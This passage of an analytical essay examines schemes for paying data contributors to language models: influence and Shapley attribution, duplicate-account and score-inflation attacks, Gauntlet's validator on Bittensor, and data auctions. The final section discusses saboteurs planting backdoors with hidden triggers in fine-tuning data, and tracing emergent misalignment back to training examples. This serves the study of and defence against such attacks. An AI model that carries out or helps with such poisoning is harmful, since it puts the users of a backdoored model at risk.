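| MAGIC | Traces every step of training exactly | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Approximates training in a few segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Uses only the final model, with approximate curvature | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses only the final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards through the training run to calculate how a test score would change if each example had slightly more or less weight. On Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA on instruction data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the true results when a random 1% of the data was left out, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

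MAGIC takes as much compute as three to five training runs for each score it is used to explain. If pay depends on a single average over the trusted set, one calculation covers every contributor and takes less than a tenth of the compute of 51 runs. Quirke and colleagues applied MAGIC to a single average score for biosecurity knowledge on a model with 7 billion weights. Retraining without the tenth of the tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the error by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random tenth.

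For payment, though, MAGIC has several limits. Its accuracy falls as more data is removed, so it suits fifty specialists with 2% each better than ten hospitals with 10% each. It describes one training run, so the developer has to average several to reduce the effect of chance. Calculating separate payments for many test questions multiplies the computation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) covered 500 questions with 50 backward passes, but reached only 39% of MAGIC's accuracy on a small fine-tuned model. And because MAGIC predicts the effects of small changes to the full dataset, it would probably assign Ann and Ben almost nothing, just as leave-one-out does.

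The methods that need less computation may also credit the wrong people. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For each fact that a model had learned only from those sentences, they examined the ten training examples with the highest influence scores. At best, 35% of these examples mentioned both halves of the fact. With one method and Wikipedia text, 66% mentioned only one half, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These fragments may have helped a little, but paying the contributors of the top ten examples would give most of the money to people who never stated the fact.

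Sindlinger and colleagues studied pre-training, and fine-tuning may be easier. Still, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that an ordinary text search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues call the problem "still largely unsolved" and point out that commercial services don't disclose their training data. A contributor who can't see the rest of the data can't check his share.

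### Copies and extra accounts

Suppose Ben registers a second time and submits a copy of his data. Each of the three accounts now adds 10 points only if it joins first, so each gets 3.33. The model is no better, but Ben's pay rises to 6.67 and Ann's falls from 5 to 3.33. With nine accounts, he would collect 9.

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that submitting the same data under two identities never lowers a contributor's combined Shapley value, provided that data has diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing new. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports a test with handwritten digits in which one party's combined value rose as it added copies, while the honest party's value fell.

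Other rules remove Ben's gain, but someone else bears the cost. The table shows what Ann and Ben would each receive.

| Rule | Before the copy: Ann, Ben | After the copy: Ann, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5, 5 | 3.33, 6.67 |
| Banzhaf value | 5, 5 | 2.5, 5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Pay by arrival, Ann first | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |

The Banzhaf value averages what a person adds to every possible group, giving each group equal weight. After Ben adds his copy, Ann could join four groups, but she adds 10 points only to the empty one, so she gets 2.5. The copy halves Ann's pay and leaves Ben's total unchanged. An honest third person with the same data would halve both Ann's and Ben's pay.

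The 2019 paper instead changes the score that the Shapley value divides among contributors. With this change, the copier's accounts in its digit test had the same total value as the honest party, no matter how many copies there were.

Paying by order of arrival stops copying because a later copy improves nothing. *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression* (Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2019) develops a scheme of this kind, which takes data in batches as it arrives and pays people for how much their data reduces the error on a test set. For linear models, the paper proves that honest reporting is best for a contributor if the others are honest too. It counts the higher pay for early data as an advantage. But if Ann's hospital needs a month longer than Ben's to get permission to share its records, she earns nothing for equally good work. Someone who obtained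 her data could also submit it before she did.

A developer could also merge near-identical datasets, value them as one, and split the payment among the people who submitted them. This again depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same person. Like a filter for copies, merging would treat some honest work as duplicated.

### Tailoring data to the measure

In federated training, contributors can cheat during the valuation itself. Suppose two hospitals, North and South, can each improve accuracy by 6 points alone and by 10 together. North's Shapley value is half of 6 plus half of $10-6$, or 5. Calculating it requires each hospital to train alone, on data the server can't inspect. If North secretly uses better data in that run and improves accuracy by 9 points, its value rises to 6.5 and South's falls to 3.5. This changes only the payments, because the joint model is already finished.

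Zheng and colleagues generalise this to contributors who present better data in some combinations and worse data in others. In their experiments, doing so raised a contributor's Shapley value by up to 210%. They propose a modified measure, Truth-Shapley, under which contributors do best by being honest in these extra runs. A developer who holds all the data avoids this problem because it can do the retraining itself.

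Contributors can also alter the data they submit. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) assumes a developer that buys data repeatedly and keeps most of the old data each time. For every test example, the developer pays a fixed sum for each of the 100 most influential training examples. A dishonest contributor can't see the training set, the test set or the model's weights, and can make only small changes to genuine examples.

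They tested two approaches. In the first, the cheat trains imitation models on similar data to learn which changes would raise his pay. In the second, he only queries the developer's existing model and relies on the tendency of influence methods to give unusual examples high scores. Across tests with images and text, his share of the payments rose to between 1.9 and 6.4 times what the unaltered data would have earned. In the most successful case, 100 of 11,000 examples earned 6.31% of the money instead of 0.98%. Random changes of the same size had little effect.

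The cheat is a strategic contributor who wants pay and doesn't care about the model. In the text experiment, which used a very small model trained on Shakespeare, the cheat's share rose from 0.35% to 0.92%. Nobody tested a large fine-tuned model, and someone who contributes only once would have less to learn from. Discounting unusual examples would cut the cheat's pay, but it would also cut the pay of specialists in children's heart disease.

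### Gauntlet: paying strangers for updates

Gauntlet has paid contributors real money, in crypto tokens, for improving a language model. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) used it to pre-train a model with 1.2 billion weights on Bittensor, a blockchain network. Anyone could take part anonymously and without permission. Participants trained the model on their own machines and sent in updates, and a program called a validator determined what the updates were worth.

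The validator applies a small part of an update $\Delta$ to the current weights $\theta$ and measures how far the error falls on random training text:

$$\text{score} = L(\theta) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the step. Someone who sends back an unchanged model scores zero, whereas the pass mark in Commey and colleagues' scheme could let them collect full pay. Because the scores fluctuate from round to round and the validator could test only five participants at a time, it ranks those five and updates a long-term rating for each, using a system designed for multiplayer games.

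To catch copied work, the validator assigns each participant their own text to train on. A participant's update should improve the model more on that text than on other text. If their updates repeatedly fail to do so, their score falls towards zero. Late, malformed or out-of-date submissions also lower the score.

Pay is proportional to the square of the difference between a participant's final score and the lowest participant's. Someone with ten processors therefore earns more by combining them in one strong account than by running ten weak ones. Squaring doesn't deter copying, because two accounts that send the same strong update would earn nearly twice as much as one. The assigned text has to deter copying instead.

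The run lasted 20,000 rounds, and the finished model scored within half a point of a conventionally trained one on three standard tests, though participants may have used more data than the conventional run. Lidin and colleagues didn't repeat the run without the payments, so the result shows that open participation can produce a working model, but not how much the incentives contributed.

They acknowledge that some malicious behaviour could escape detection, and that a single huge update could do damage before the ratings adjusted. According to Learn Bittensor, this happened one Christmas Day, when someone disrupted the whole project with updates that contained very large numbers, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing it. Gauntlet now rescales updates so that no participant can dominate the average.

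Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, later used Gauntlet in a much larger run, pre-training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama-2-70B from 2023. Participation was open in principle, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) puts the number of participants at about twenty.

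The company behind it, Covenant AI, also ran a contest called Crusades. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* reports that participants "broke" the first version within a day. Covenant has since left Bittensor in a dispute over who controls the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*.

The before-and-after test could also work in fine-tuning wherever contributors send updates, as hospitals do in federated training. The check for copied work wouldn't transfer, because Gauntlet's developers assign the text each participant trains on, whereas a hospital trains on private records that the server never sees. Rescaling is also safer in pre-training, where everyone uses the same kind of text, so honest updates should be similar in size. Covenant's fine-tuning took place outside the open network, so neither run tested the scheme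 on fine-tuning.

*Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) describes WinFLoRA, a scheme for federated fine-tuning with LoRA that comes closer to paying contributors this way. Contributors can add noise to their updates to protect privacy, and the server gives more weight to those who add less. This rewards less noisy updates, but a saboteur could send a harmful update with very little noise.

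### Promises to pay for domain data

OpenLedger, a blockchain project, collects specialised data for domain models and promises to pay contributors according to their data's influence on a model. It also says it confiscates deposits from those who submit adversarial data. To show that this design works, OpenLedger would have to compare its payments with the results of retraining and test its penalties on poison that someone else had planted. Both the payments and the penalties need an accurate influence score, and the penalties also need a way to recognise poison. With correlations like the 0.18 to 0.39 found on GPT-2 for the methods that need less computation, many honest contributors would receive the wrong amount.

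Institutions such as hospitals and publishers also have costs that the developer doesn't know. Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues (2025), in *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing in the Era of Large Language Models*, propose an auction for them. Each institution reports its cost $c$, and the developer estimates the data's quality $q$ and its contribution $\phi$ to the model. It ranks the institutions by

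$$\frac{c}{q\,\phi}$$

and buys from the lowest upwards until the reported costs reach its budget. The payment should be the highest cost an institution could have reported and still been chosen. Exaggerating the cost then can't raise the payment and may lose the sale, so an honest report of the cost is best whatever the others do.

The proof assumes that contributors can't manipulate $q$ or $\phi$, so the auction is strategyproof for reported costs but not for the data itself, which is what a poisoner changes. The paper suggests estimating $\phi$ with influence functions, but Wang and colleagues showed that contributors can inflate influence scores. If the developer instead measures $\phi$ by leaving out one institution at a time, two hospitals with the same valuable records could both rank last.

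The claim about the budget also appears to be wrong. Take a budget of 100 and three institutions with equal quality and contribution and costs of 40, 50 and 90. The developer buys from the two cheapest. The one with a cost of 40 could have reported up to 50, and the one with a cost of 50 could have reported up to 60, so their payments come to 110. (The paper's formula actually uses the lowest cost that would still win. That would be zero here, and nobody would take part.)

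A second version pays contributors a share of the model's future revenue, in proportion to $q\phi$, instead of cash. It needs less money upfront but depends even more on the scores. Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues offer only theory and say that real-world pilots are essential.

### Harm that the test never meets

All these measures depend on how data affects a test score, so a saboteur loses nothing for a backdoor if the test doesn't contain its trigger, and he is still paid for his other examples. Suppose 50 of his 100 examples are poisoned, which can be enough for a simple backdoor, and the other 50 raise accuracy by 0.1 points. At \$5,000 a point, he earns \$500. If one of 1,000 test questions contains the trigger and the model gets it wrong because of him, that error cancels the 0.1-point gain and he earns nothing. He would lose the same \$500 for a backdoor that recommends a lethal dose as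 for one that misspells a name, because accuracy counts all wrong answers equally.

A developer can penalize known harms more heavily, because Shapley values on different tests can be added together. It could pay contributors for accuracy and deduct a large amount for data that leads to, say, dangerous drug advice. This doesn't help with an unknown trigger, which the harm test would miss too.

Once someone has noticed bad behaviour in a model, influence methods can help trace it to the training data. Quirke and colleagues describe a study in which a language model graded answers for emergent misalignment and an influence method identified the training data behind the bad ones. Removing that data reduced the misalignment at least as much as removing the data flagged by a leading harmful-content classifier. If the developer had held back some of the payment, it could then reclaim money from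 whoever supplied the data.

Even then, the Shapley value may charge the wrong people if the poison works only in combination with clean data, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Suppose there are 49 honest contributors and one saboteur, and the developer sets the damage at \$10,000. If the poison needs just one honest contributor's batch to complete the backdoor, the saboteur pays \$9,800 and the honest contributors pay \$200 between them. If it needs all 49 honest batches, each of the 50 contributors pays \$200.
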